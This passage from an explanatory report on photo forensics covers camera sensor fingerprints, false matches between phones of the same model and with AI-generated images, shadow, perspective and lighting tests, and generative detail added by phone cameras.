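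Forgers can also try to remove a fingerprint by denoising the picture or subtracting an estimate of the pattern. Fridrich considers complete suppression difficult, but ordinary editing sometimes removes the fingerprint by accident. Nebioglu and colleagues found that the common inpainting tools described earlier destroy the correlation with the sensor fingerprint across the whole picture. The correlation returned to exactly its earlier value wherever they copied the original background back.

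### Phones that share a pattern

False matches can occur without forgery. Iuliani and colleagues tested 372 phones of 45 models and 114 cameras of 25 models, using photographs that their owners had posted. They compared each fingerprint with pictures by other owners of the same model and counted how often the PCE exceeded 60. Many models did well, including the iPhone 11 Pro Max, which had no false matches, but others did very badly.

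The last column of the table gives 1 divided by the false-match rate, which is the highest likelihood ratio a match could provide for "this copy" over "another copy".

| Model | Pictures from other copies that matched | A match favours "this copy" by at most |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% | 5.5 |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 28.6% | 3.5 |
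| Nokia PureView 808 | 48.4% | 2.1 |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% | 1.01 |

The Fujifilm files contain each camera's serial number, so the owners cannot have shared one camera. On several models, wrong cameras often scored well above the right camera's typical score, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem.

The iPhone 11 Pro matches seem to have come from portrait mode, in which the phone blurs the background in software. According to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025), blurring removes noise and would make the background look unnaturally clean next to a sharp face, so the phone adds artificial noise. Apple builds this noise by scaling a fixed pattern according to brightness and ISO setting, and phones of the same model and software version share the pattern. It is stronger than PRNU, so portraits from different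 phones match through their backgrounds. One of the three affected owners had posted only portraits, and only other people's portraits falsely matched that owner's fingerprint. Leaving the blurred regions out of the comparison greatly reduced the false matches.

In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río report a repeating diagonal pattern of unknown origin in ordinary photographs from the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. It occurs in the versions sold outside the United States, which use a different chip from the American ones. A fingerprint from one S10 matched most pictures from all four models, including pictures from a different lens and sensor on the same phone. Chiara Albisani, Massimo Iuliani and Alessandro Piva had earlier found that every block they analysed in plain test pictures from S9 phones correlated with the others. In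 the cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, most match scores were above 10,000 whether or not the picture came from the phone being tested.

The sensor's real fingerprint is still present beneath the diagonals. The researchers estimated it from raw pictures taken with the S10, because raw pictures bypass the processing that adds the diagonals. This fingerprint identified 94% of the phone's ordinary photographs and produced no false matches at the usual threshold. Most of the misses were pictures that the phone had merged from several frames. The method requires the phone itself, so it doesn't help when the police have only pictures. It also can't be used with the A-series phones, which don't save raw files.

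Phones have become more similar since then. Loison and colleagues compared recent phones only with others of the same model and software version. They had to raise the PCE threshold to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the version, to limit false matches to 5%. With false matches held to that rate, only 11.2% of genuine pictures from an iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1 matched their own phone, so a match was 2.2 times as likely for the right phone as for a wrong one.

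The remedy is to subtract the average score the picture gets against other phones of the same model. If a picture scores 1,600 against the suspect's phone and 1,500 on average against three others, most of the 1,600 comes from the component the phones share, and only the remaining 100 is evidence that the suspect's phone took it. With this correction, 93.8% of the pictures from the same iPhone version matched at the same 5% false-match rate, and the ratio rose to about 19. The gains were smaller for the Google and Samsung phones.

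This probably overstates what the correction would do in a real case. Whenever Loison and colleagues tested a wrong phone, the right one was among the others whose average they subtracted, which pushed the wrong phone's score down. A suspect's phone would not get this advantage if the police had never seen the phone that took the photo. The groups were also small, with two to six phones each, and the researchers say the method is not ready for casework.

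### Generated pictures that match real phones

No sensor captures a generated picture, so it should not match any phone's fingerprint. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 phones. At the threshold of 60, every ChatGPT picture matched every phone, and the false-match rate for Firefly was 61%. Klier and Baier point out that somebody could generate an abuse image to incriminate another person, and the standard procedure would then seem to confirm that the person's phone took it.

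They traced the problem to an anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures. When they compared pictures with a fingerprint of the generator, made from three of its images, the correlation peaked at the last pixel. After they cropped all the pictures and fingerprints to the central 512 by 512 pixels, no generated picture matched any phone. Pictures still matched their own generator's fingerprint if the generator had made them at the same size as the images used for the fingerprint, with a median PCE of about 85,000 for ChatGPT and 3,400 for Firefly.

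Cropping makes real photographs harder to match to their cameras. The PCE grows with the number of pixels, and a 512 by 512 crop keeps about one in 46 pixels of a 12-megapixel picture. A genuine photograph that scored 2,000 at full size would score about 43 after the crop and no longer count as a match. Klier and Baier showed that generated pictures still match their generators after cropping, because generators leave far stronger patterns, but did not report how often cropped photographs still match their own phones. An examiner could instead leave out just the corners and keep most of the pixels, but nobody seems to have tested whether this removes the false matches as reliably.

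An easier check is to compare the picture with a few unrelated phones. A real photograph cannot come from 22 phones, so an examiner who had done this with one of the ChatGPT pictures would have noticed immediately that something was wrong. The set of phones dated from 2021 and the collection of generated pictures was small, so the exact rates may differ for other phones and generators.

Klier and Baier also compared the noise in generated pictures with the noise in photographs. PRNU grows in proportion to the light, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that a generator's noise does not depend on brightness. But in both groups noise was stronger in darker areas, and its correlation with brightness averaged about −0.5. Klier and Baier suggest that generators may have learned this relation from photographs.

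### What a match and a non-match are worth

The value of a match depends mostly on which other camera might have taken the picture. If the alternative is a random camera of a different model, a PCE far above 60 is usually still very strong evidence, provided that the examiner has ruled out software such as Adobe's, which leaves the same pattern in pictures from different cameras. If the alternative is another phone of the same model, it may be nearly worthless. Suppose ten employees each have a Galaxy S10, and one of those phones must have taken the picture. At the false-match rate in the table, a match with one phone raises the probability that it took the picture from 10% to at most 38%.

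An examiner can make a match much stronger by comparing the photograph against several phones of the same model and software version. Raw test pictures from the seized phone also help, as does checking that the match doesn't depend on the corners or on a blurred background. If the score still stands out, the match is unlikely to be an accident. Someone could still have copied the fingerprint deliberately, but the triangle test can make that less likely if the owner has published photographs and kept the originals.

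A non-match is strong evidence that another camera took the picture only if the file is large and has changed little since capture. In the million-photograph test, 2.4% of genuine pictures failed to match, so a non-match was about 42 times as likely if another camera had taken the picture as if the supposed camera had. Croitoru and colleagues tested the classic method on shrunken pictures, with five reference photographs per camera, and it ranked the right camera first only 29% of the time. If the errors fall evenly on the other 75 cameras, a wrong camera is 1.4 times as likely as the right one to miss first place. Their own neural method ranked the right camera first 74% of the time, which raises the ratio to about 3.8.

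*Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) lists other conditions that researchers have examined for their effect on the match, including JPEG compression, saturated colours, contrast changes and ISO settings. Merging several frames or blurring the background can also prevent a match. A non-match is almost no evidence that a picture was generated, since photographs from any other camera also fail to match.

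Both results can also vary within a picture. Fridrich describes a test that looks for the fingerprint in blocks of, for example, 128 by 128 pixels, after predicting from each block's brightness and texture how strongly it should correlate with the fingerprint. In a demonstration, the test located the area where somebody had used Photoshop to cover a girl with pieces of the house behind her, even after the picture was compressed or shrunk to 60% of its size. The test would miss an edit that keeps the original pixels and changes only their colour, such as turning an ordinary stain into a bloodstain.

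## Light, shadow and perspective in the scene

When a website shrinks a photograph, it removes much of the sensor's fingerprint, but straight roads in the picture stay straight and shadows keep their directions. Examiners can therefore test the geometry of pictures that have lost their camera traces, checking whether one camera and one set of lights could have produced everything in the frame. A composite can fail this test because its parts came from different scenes, and a generated picture can fail it because the generator never builds a scene with lamps and solid objects.

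### Parallel lines and mirrors

An ideal camera with focal length f projects a point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance in front of the lens, to the image position (fX/Z, fY/Z). A straight line from that point in the direction (a, b, c) reaches (X + ta, Y + tb, Z + tc) after a distance t, and as t grows, the image of this position approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, so the images of parallel lines converge on the same point, called their vanishing point. The exception is lines parallel to the sensor, which have c = 0 and stay parallel in the picture.

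*Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) describes how to check a scene's perspective using vanishing points. If the edges of a kitchen counter are parallel to the lines of the floor tiles, they must share the tiles' vanishing point, even though the counter is higher than the floor. If the counter stands at an angle to the tiles, its edges have a different vanishing point, which must still lie on the floor's horizon line.

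The same rule applies to flat mirrors. A mirror shows each object as far behind the glass as the object is in front of it, so a line joining a point to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror. These lines are parallel in the scene, so they share a vanishing point in the photograph, which is also where the camera's reflection would appear if the mirror reached that far. An examiner can join a person's nose, shoulder and hand to their reflections and check whether the three lines meet at one point. The rule doesn't hold for curved glass or rippling water.

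A small measurement error can greatly shift the point where two lines meet. Suppose two edges of a counter are 100 pixels apart at one end and 90 pixels apart at the other, 300 pixels away. When extended, they meet 3,000 pixels from the wide end. If the examiner measures the narrow end as 92 pixels, the meeting point moves to 3,750 pixels, and at 88 pixels it moves to 2,500. A vanishing point that is 500 pixels from where it should be therefore proves nothing by itself. The examiner has to work out how far the marked points would have to move for the lines to agree, which in this case is only about 2 pixels.

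### A shadow test in pixel coordinates

A ray from a light that grazes the corner of a box lands on the ground at the corner's shadow. The light, the corner and the shadow therefore lie on one straight line, and a camera without distortion records it as a straight line. If an examiner draws a line in the picture from any shadow point through the point that cast it, the line must pass through the light. This holds for the sun and for a desk lamp, and the ground doesn't have to be flat.

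In the following invented picture, x counts pixels from the left edge and y counts them downward from the top edge.

| Person | Shadow point | Point that cast it | Where the line reaches the top edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (100, 900) | (200, 600) | (400, 0) |
| Woman | (700, 900) | (600, 600) | (400, 0) |
| Child | (1000, 900) | (950, 600) | (850, 0) |

Each line rises 300 pixels between its two marked points and 900 pixels from the shadow to the top edge, so it moves sideways three times as far over the full distance as it does between the points. The man's line reaches the top edge at 100 + 3 × 100 = 400, and the woman's at 700 − 3 × 100 = 400. If the sun is at (400, 0), both of their shadows are right. The child's line reaches the top edge at 1000 − 3 × 50 = 850, which is 450 pixels from the sun.

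The three shadows can't come from one light, but this doesn't prove that somebody pasted in the child. Any two lines that aren't parallel meet somewhere. The man's and the child's shadow lines meet at (700, −900), above the frame, where the sun could also be. In that case, the woman's shadow would be the inconsistent one. A fourth shadow whose line passes through (400, 0) would show that the child's shadow is inconsistent instead.

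The miss is far too large to be a measurement error. The child's line reaches the top edge at 3 × (the x of the object point) − 2 × (the x of the shadow point), so 5-pixel errors in both points shift it by at most 25 pixels. To bring it to 400, the examiner would need to have misplaced both points by 90 pixels in opposite directions. If the image is shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, the miss is still 112 pixels, and an examiner can still mark a sharp point to within a few pixels.

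Small or distant figures are harder to test. If a person's head and its shadow are only 30 pixels apart vertically and the light is 600 pixels above the shadow, 2-pixel errors in marking both points can shift the line through them by 78 pixels at the height of the light.

Soft shadows also make the verdict less certain. The sun is a disc about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow blurs by nearly 1 centimetre for every metre the light travels between the object and the ground. With the sun 30 degrees high, the top of an 8-metre lamp post is 16 metres from its shadow, and the slant of the light stretches the blur to about 30 centimetres along the ground. Light from a large window blurs shadows much more, and on an overcast day there may be no usable shadow.

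Sometimes an examiner can't tell which part of an object cast a sharp shadow, because a sleeve or a hat has no corners. In the method Farid describes, the examiner then draws a wedge from the shadow point that takes in the whole object. If any part of the child's hat between x = 850 and x = 1000 could have cast the shadow, the wedge reaches the top edge between x = 550 and x = 1000, which still excludes x = 400. If the child's arm extends to x = 800 and might have cast the shadow, the wedge includes x = 400 and the inconsistency disappears.

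When the sun is behind the camera, it projects to the lower half of the image plane, so the examiner must extend each line from the object through the shadow instead. The test also assumes a single dominant light. On a street at night, two people under different lamps can each cast one dark shadow, and the lines from their shadows will meet at different places even in an authentic photograph.

In sunlight, the shadows of upright posts on level ground are parallel in the scene, but in a photograph they usually converge or fan out, like railway tracks. Popular advice sometimes gets this wrong. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) tells readers that shadows from the sun should be parallel. A reader who expected parallel shadows in the picture would reject many genuine photographs.

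### Light on faces and surfaces

Shading gives an examiner another way to estimate where the light is, even without a shadow. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light and grows darker as it turns away. For one distant lamp, the brightness at a point is

I = L · N + A

where L is an arrow towards the lamp whose length is the lamp's strength, N is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface, and A is the light that arrives evenly from all around. If the lamp's strength is 100 and A is 40, a patch of skin facing the lamp has a brightness of 140, a patch turned 60 degrees away has 90, and a patch turned 90 degrees away has 40. An examiner who knows the shape of a face can solve for L, repeat this for a second face, and compare the two directions.

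Real scenes are lit by several lamps, the sky and light reflected from walls. *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) uses a richer model that describes this lighting with nine numbers. One gives the overall level of light, three give its balance between up and down, left and right, and front and back, and five describe finer patterns. Measuring brightness at nine or more suitable points on a surface of known shape is enough to solve for all nine numbers.

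To estimate the lighting, the examiner needs to know which way the object's surface faces, which is hard to tell from a photograph. The examiner can calculate this at each pixel for a sphere, and software can now estimate three-dimensional models of faces and bodies well enough to use. For other objects, the examiner can use the outline, where the surface faces exactly sideways to the camera and its direction is visible in the picture. The outline alone gives five of the nine numbers that describe the lighting, but those five don't show whether the light comes from the front or the back.

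The model assumes distant lamps and a matte surface of one colour that doesn't cast shadows on itself. On a real face, the nose shades the cheek, the skin is oily and there may be make-up, so a small difference in lighting between two faces is weak evidence of manipulation. A man lit from the left beside a woman lit equally strongly from the right is much harder to explain, unless each is standing next to a lamp.

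### Geometry in generated pictures, 2022 to 2026

Farid applied the three line tests to pictures from DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022. In 25 kitchens with tiled floors, the lines between the tiles met at a common vanishing point to within a few pixels, but the counter's vanishing point never matched the floor's. In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, the shadows looked plausible, but the lines never met at a single light. Reflections were worse. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur at a vanity mirror, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. The generator got each part of a scene roughly right, but distant parts were inconsistent with each other.

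If none of 25 pictures passes a test, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 11%. Suppose 95% of genuine photographs pass. That figure is invented, because Farid didn't run the same tests on real pictures. Passing would then have favoured "photograph" over "DALL·E 2" by a factor of at least 8.

Farid compared the lighting in 50 generated pictures of a concrete garden sphere with that in 50 photographs of such spheres. The typical lighting was similar (R² = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), except that the generated spheres tended to be lit from the front and back at once. Farid then measured five spheres in each of 10 generated garden scenes. Spheres in the same picture should share the same light, but their lighting estimates agreed only moderately, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69. Some of this disagreement may be measurement error, but it is unclear how much, because there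 was no matching set of photographs with five real spheres for comparison.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the comparison and tested it on far more pictures. To test whether geometry alone can reveal that a picture was generated, they first trained an ordinary classifier on pixels and kept the pictures that it misjudged or could not classify with confidence. Then they trained three more classifiers on geometric data extracted from the pictures, without the pictures themselves. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines that a program detected, and the third a map of the estimated perspective at each pixel.

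Depending on the test set, such a classifier had a 72% to 97% chance of rating a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. On indoor pictures that the pixel classifier couldn't decide, the line classifier scored 82% on this measure. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off with equal error rates would catch 74% of the generated pictures and flag 26% of the real ones. A flag would then multiply the odds that a picture was generated by only about 3.

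Combining the cues adds little. On undecided indoor pictures from the generator SDXL, the shadow classifier caught 65%, but only 1.5% were pictures that both other classifiers had missed. The classifiers were trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3. They also worked on DALL·E 3, Firefly, PixArt-α and SDXL, but not on DeepFloyd.

These scores don't measure geometric errors directly, because a classifier can also learn that generated rooms tend to have a certain number of lines or shadows, even when the scene is physically possible. Sarkar and colleagues found that such overall statistics alone did better than chance, though not as well as their classifiers. In the examples shown, heat maps of what influenced the verdicts did highlight real errors, such as two chairs lit from different sides.

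Sarkar and colleagues speculated that generators would need a new structure, not just more data, to get this right. Later work shows progress, but errors remain. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines in generated buildings still often fail to share a vanishing point, though the generators it names, such as SDXL, date from 2023. *MirrorVerse* (2025) shows that an earlier system made the reflection of a slightly turned chair look like a cutout pasted on the mirror. Its own system does significantly better. *Fill My Mirror* (September 2026) still found that generators often produced plausible reflections with the wrong orientation or position.

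The most recent shadow test includes some of 2026's leading generators. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed an object's shadow from each of 458 scenes built from real photographs. They then had four image editors add a new shadow without specifying its direction. A vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about pictures, classified each new shadow as pointing left, down or right.

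| Image editor | Shadow in the right one of three directions |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 79.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 73.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 61.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The editors are better than these figures suggest, because the model used to classify the shadows makes mistakes even on real ones. When three people checked the output of FLUX.1 Kontext, they found the shadow direction correct in 85.9% of the scenes, which leaves about one in seven wrong. The share that would fail a test with drawn lines is probably larger, because a shadow can fall in the correct third of the range and still miss the light by hundreds of pixels. Adding one shadow to a real photograph is also a different task from generating a whole scene.

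Nobody seems to have repeated Farid's measurements on the generators of late 2026, and other recent tests don't fill the gap. *ClueAegis* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies above 99% on pictures grouped under "lighting" and "shadow", but its detector takes the pixels as input, and an AI model assigned the groups. CNNSpot, an older detector that looks for statistical patterns in pixels, also scored over 90% on both groups, so a high score need not come from analysing shadows. *Grab-3D* (2025) detects generated video by its vanishing points, but it takes the camera settings for each generated clip from a matching real one, which an examiner with a single disputed clip would not have.

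### Judging by eye and measuring

Farid has recommended these tests and has also described losing confidence in judging pictures by sight. In a TED talk covered by PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* in July 2025, Farid examined a supposed photograph of soldiers with hostages. *How to Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), which reproduces part of the talk, reports that the noise residual had a star-like pattern typical of a generator, the parallel lines didn't share a vanishing point, and four lines from the soldiers' shadows came nowhere near meeting. Farid attributed the errors to AI not modeling the physics and geometry of the world. Farid also warned that "no forensic technique is perfect", according to a transcript by The Singju Post, which is why Farid ran several.

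In June 2026, a *New York Times* profile reported that Farid had begun to fail tests of telling real pictures from fakes, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). "Every image I see, I'm drawing lines for shadows," Farid says in the excerpt in The Orcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*, predicting that within a year or two human vision would be useless for telling real images from fakes. According to the part of the profile that the UCLA Faculty Association (2026) reposted, Farid was still confident of solving almost any case with enough time, but a post does most of its damage within about 20 minutes.

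The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the talk was about measuring and the loss of confidence was mainly about judging by eye. However, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported in July that fakes were evading tools Farid had created. Those tools include software that checks a speaker's mannerisms or looks for a pulse in the skin, so the report needn't mean that the line tests have stopped working.

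People do notice large errors. When Morita and colleagues showed people a correct picture beside one with the object and its shadow mirrored, people picked the correct one 90.9% of the time. But in half of the mirrored pictures, the shadow's direction had changed by 153 degrees or more. The child's line in the example above is off by only 24 degrees, and the DALL·E 2 shadows that failed Farid's test looked fine at first glance.

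Asking a chatbot is less reliable than looking at the picture yourself. On the same pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 54.1% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%. When shown a single picture, both performed close to chance, and GPT-5 called the shadow consistent 92% of the time, so that answer from it is nearly worthless as evidence.

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 50,444 people on 599 pictures. They found that people's accuracy in telling real photographs from generated ones depended on how complex the scene was and how long they saw it. A close portrait against a blurred background gives viewers little to check, and it usually has no long parallel lines or shadow on the ground for an examiner to measure.

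### Rendered scenes pass by construction

A physically based renderer places every object with the projection formula above. To decide whether a point is in shadow, it checks whether anything blocks the path from that point to the lamp. The lines in its images therefore meet where they should, and a large lamp casts a soft shadow. Reflections are also correct, because the renderer follows each ray off the mirror and into the scene. Farid accordingly treats this geometry as holding in traditional computer graphics, as it does in photographs.

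Passing the tests is no evidence against a rendered fake. If measurement errors make 5% of genuine photographs fail, they will make about 5% of renders fail too, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.95/0.95 = 1. The ratio might be 8 or more in favour of a photograph if the only alternative were a generator as weak as DALL·E 2. An examiner who reports that the geometry is consistent should therefore name the kinds of fake that the result is evidence against.

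Composite pictures are more likely to contain errors, because a forger who puts a rendered car into a real photograph must match the original camera's position and focal length and every light source. Paul Debevec showed in 1998 how to record the light at a place by photographing a mirrored ball there, but a forger working from somebody else's photograph has to guess it. *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (2025) describes software that estimates the ground's shape and the sun's direction from a single outdoor picture, then uses them to place an inserted object's shadow. The estimates are rough, so the shadow may be slightly wrong, but an examiner can detect only errors larger than the uncertainty in the examiner's own measurements.

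Generated pictures can be repaired in a similar way. *ControlVP* lets a user mark where a building's vanishing points should be, then corrects the building's edges to fit. A forger could also build a rough three-dimensional scene to get the perspective and shadows right and have a generator add realistic surfaces, though the generator might introduce new errors. Failing a geometric test is still strong evidence that something is wrong with a picture if the examiner has ruled out measurement error, lens distortion and extra lamps, but passing one becomes weaker evidence that the picture is authentic as such tools spread.

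### Checking against the world outside the picture

Any renderer can follow the public rules that govern geometry inside the frame, but a forger has to find out the facts about a particular place and day. Sunlight is the easiest of these to check. At midday on 21 June in London, the sun is about 62 degrees high, so a 2-metre post casts a shadow of 1.1 metres. If the post's shadow in the picture is 3.5 metres long, the sun was only about 30 degrees high, which at midday fits mid-October or late February. To measure the shadow, the examiner needs level ground and an object of known size on it.

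A genuine photograph can also show a mismatch of this kind if somebody gave it the wrong date or the camera clock was off. An error of one hour shifts the expected position of the sun by up to 15 degrees. A match is only weak evidence of authenticity, because a careful forger can calculate the sun's position and set the lamp in the renderer accordingly. Weather records have similar limits. Rain at the nearest station makes a dry street suspicious, but anybody can look up the weather before making a picture.

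The best checks use details that the forger had no reason to know about. A street changes from week to week as scaffolding goes up or a shop replaces its window display, and published street photographs may be years old. An examiner can visit the place or find pictures from the same week to check such details. Shiny objects are especially useful because a car door or a pair of sunglasses reflects what was behind the camera. A forger who models only the visible side of the street will have to omit parts of those reflections or invent them.

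Independent pictures of the same event provide the strongest check of this kind. If two photographs show the same square at the same moment from different positions, a point in one can match only points along a single line in the other. A flag or a raised arm must therefore appear in compatible positions in both. A forger with a three-dimensional model can render any number of consistent views, but can't easily change the pictures that strangers took. The examiner must establish that the sources are independent, since one person may control several accounts.

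Kamali and colleagues suggest comparing the shape of a person's ears, nose and mouth with known photographs, citing a generated image of Pope Francis with the wrong earlobes. They also recommend searching for earlier copies of the picture, which can show that it is an old photograph with a new caption.

A lack of other pictures is stronger evidence of forgery for some events than for others. If thousands of people attended a rally but only one picture shows a fight on the stage, that picture is suspect. If the picture shows two people meeting in a private room, one would expect no other pictures whether or not the meeting happened. A forger who understands this will choose the private room, where investigators also have no weather to check or street to visit.

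## When the camera itself generates part of the picture

Examiners like to compare a disputed picture with a camera original, a file that nobody has changed since the camera saved it. They assume that everything in the original came through the lens and onto the sensor, but on many phones, neural networks in the image pipeline now add detail before the phone saves the file.

### The moon photographs

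In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested how Samsung phones took such detailed pictures of the moon. According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), the tester blurred a picture of the moon to remove its detail, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen. The photograph contained detail that was not on the screen. The tester then put two moons side by side, and BGR's *Samsung Accused Of Faking Galaxy S23 Ultra's Amazing Moon Photos* reports that only one gained detail, whereas ordinary sharpening would presumably have affected both.

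Samsung explains on its support site that the phone recognises the moon, merges more than 10 frames, and then runs a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning. Users can switch this off. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* reported the company's reply that it "does not apply any image overlaying". That is compatible with the experiment, because a network trained on many moon pictures can produce craters from a grey smudge without pasting in a stored picture.

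The effect doesn't always appear. PhoneArena's *Samsung phones take "artificial" moon photos* repeated the test and at first got a picture that looked even less like the moon, but agreed with the tester after changing the set-up. The phone has to recognise the moon first, and Samsung notes that clouds can prevent this.

The moon is an easy subject for such software because nearly the same side always faces the Earth, so detail learned from other people's pictures is mostly right. This method doesn't work for a distant number plate, because pictures of other plates don't show which characters are on it.

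### Why a network invents detail

Software that enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction has to produce 16 pixels from each one it receives. Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images* that how the software handles the missing information depends on how its developers trained it.

Suppose a blurred digit is equally likely to be a 6 or an 8, and one pixel would be 200 in a 6 and 0 in an 8. If training penalises the squared error, the best output is 100, which gives an error of 10,000 either way. Choosing 0 or 200 gives no error half of the time and 40,000 the other half, an average of 20,000. A network trained this way therefore produces a grey smudge. Generative training also penalises output that doesn't look like a real photograph, such as a smudge, so the network learns to draw a crisp digit, which in this example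 is wrong half of the time.

Punnappurath and colleagues, most of them at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, tried both kinds of training on one image-enlarging network. After the generative stage, the digits 9 and 6 looked like 0. In another test, a network for correcting exposure added clouds to a part of the sky that was pure white in the original.

Google discloses that its Pixel 10 Pro uses such a network. Up to 30x zoom, the phone relies on merged frames and several cameras. Beyond that, it runs a diffusion model that extrapolates details the sensor "couldn't physically capture", according to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*. The phone's longest lens magnifies 5x, so a 100x picture uses only 1/400 of the sensor's area. If the sensor has 48 megapixels, that is 120,000 pixels, fewer than in a 400-by-400 picture.

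The results of generative zoom vary. Android Authority showed a 100x photo in which a passenger jet's engine wasn't attached to the wing. A Tom's Guide reviewer compared the phone's picture of the moon with one from a telescope and found the craters convincing but "not entirely accurate" (*I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*). *Samsung could follow Pixel’s Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer* (Simons and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Honor and vivo also used generative zoom by November 2026. It also identifies an unreleased Samsung tool whose description warns that generated details "may differ from the actual scene".

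### Recovering the picture from before the network

The phone briefly holds a version of the picture without the generated detail. Punnappurath and colleagues proposed saving a mask, 64 to 300 KB in size, that marks the generated pixels. The mask would show which parts of the picture not to trust, but not what they looked like before. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to recover the earlier version.

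Their camera would store a small neural network in the photograph's metadata. One part, the encoder, is the same for every picture taken in a given mode, such as zoom or night, and describes each pixel and its surroundings with 64 numbers. The other part, the decoder, takes these numbers and the pixel's position and calculates a correction:

recovered pixel = final pixel − correction

When it takes a photograph, the camera has both versions of the picture, so it can adjust the decoder to that photograph in 1,000 small steps. Anyone who later has the file can run the stored network on it without the phone.

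The encoder takes 127 KB and the decoder 53 KB, which together add about 5 to 9% to a 12-megapixel photograph of 2 to 4 MB. Masud and colleagues measured accuracy in decibels (dB), where higher is better. A score of P corresponds to a typical error of 255/10^(P/20) grey levels, given in brackets below. The last column gives the accuracy of a much larger network, of 64 MB, that worked from the final picture alone.

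| Test pictures | With the stored network | Without stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged natural scenes | 32.96 dB (5.7) | 32.25 dB (6.2) |
| Enlarged text | 31.26 dB (7.0) | 27.22 dB (11.1) |
| Brightened dark scenes | 36.34 dB (3.9) | 23.04 dB (18.0) |

The stored data help a lot with text and dark scenes, but hardly at all with natural scenes. The score for dark scenes overstates how well the method works, because it measures how well the network recovers the dark original, where a small error can be a large share of a pixel's value. For example, an error of 4 is more than a quarter of a pixel value of 15.

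The 53 KB specific to a 12-megapixel picture amount to about one bit for every 28 pixels, so the recovered picture is an estimate. The method uses no generative training, though, so it should err towards blur more than towards false letters. In one real photograph, the phone-style enhancement turned "mail" into "mall", and the method restored "mail". It also undid a change from GQB to 608 on a number plate. Masud and colleagues chose the number plate by hand, and they don't report how often the method restores altered characters correctly, which a court would need to know.

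The method was not tested in a phone. Adjusting the decoder took about 3 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the pictures came from public collections because outsiders can rarely get the intermediate images from a phone's pipeline. The stored network was also left unprotected. A forger could replace it with one that produces a fake original, and social media sites would remove the network along with the other metadata.

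### Three definitions of an authentic photograph

An authentic photograph could be one that nobody has altered since it left the camera, one faithful to the sensor data, or one faithful to the scene. Ordinary phone pictures can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

| Definition | Night-mode shot | Portrait with computed blur | Digitally zoomed sign with generated letters |
|---|---|---|---|
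| Unaltered since leaving the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful to the sensor data | Yes, if the phone only merged and brightened frames | Not in the background | No |
| Faithful to the scene | Yes, except for the brightness | Yes, except for the sharpness of the background | Only if the letters happen to be right |

"Unaltered since leaving the camera" is the easiest definition to check, but all three pictures meet it, including the one that shows the wrong words on a sign. The result also depends on which app generates the detail. Google's users have to switch on generative zoom before they take the picture, while Samsung's unreleased tool works in the gallery app afterwards. Under this definition, the same invented letter would be authentic on a Google phone and an alteration on a Samsung phone.

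A night shot can be faithful to the sensor data even if no single exposure looked like it. When a phone averages ten dark frames, it reduces the random noise by a factor of about 3.2 (√10), and every value in the result comes from measurements. The IPTC (2024), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, calls this "computational capture". The category covers frames that a device merges without generative AI, including the high-dynamic-range pictures common on phones. A night mode that uses a generative network would not qualify. In tests by Masud and colleagues, brightening a dark picture with a generative network made a QR code unreadable.

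The sensor data can themselves be hard to pin down. Punnappurath and colleagues point out that many phones save a merged composite even as their "raw" file, so a generative merging step could put invented detail there too. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro offers a signed capture mode that should show "exactly what the camera sensor saw", in the company's words as quoted by Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*

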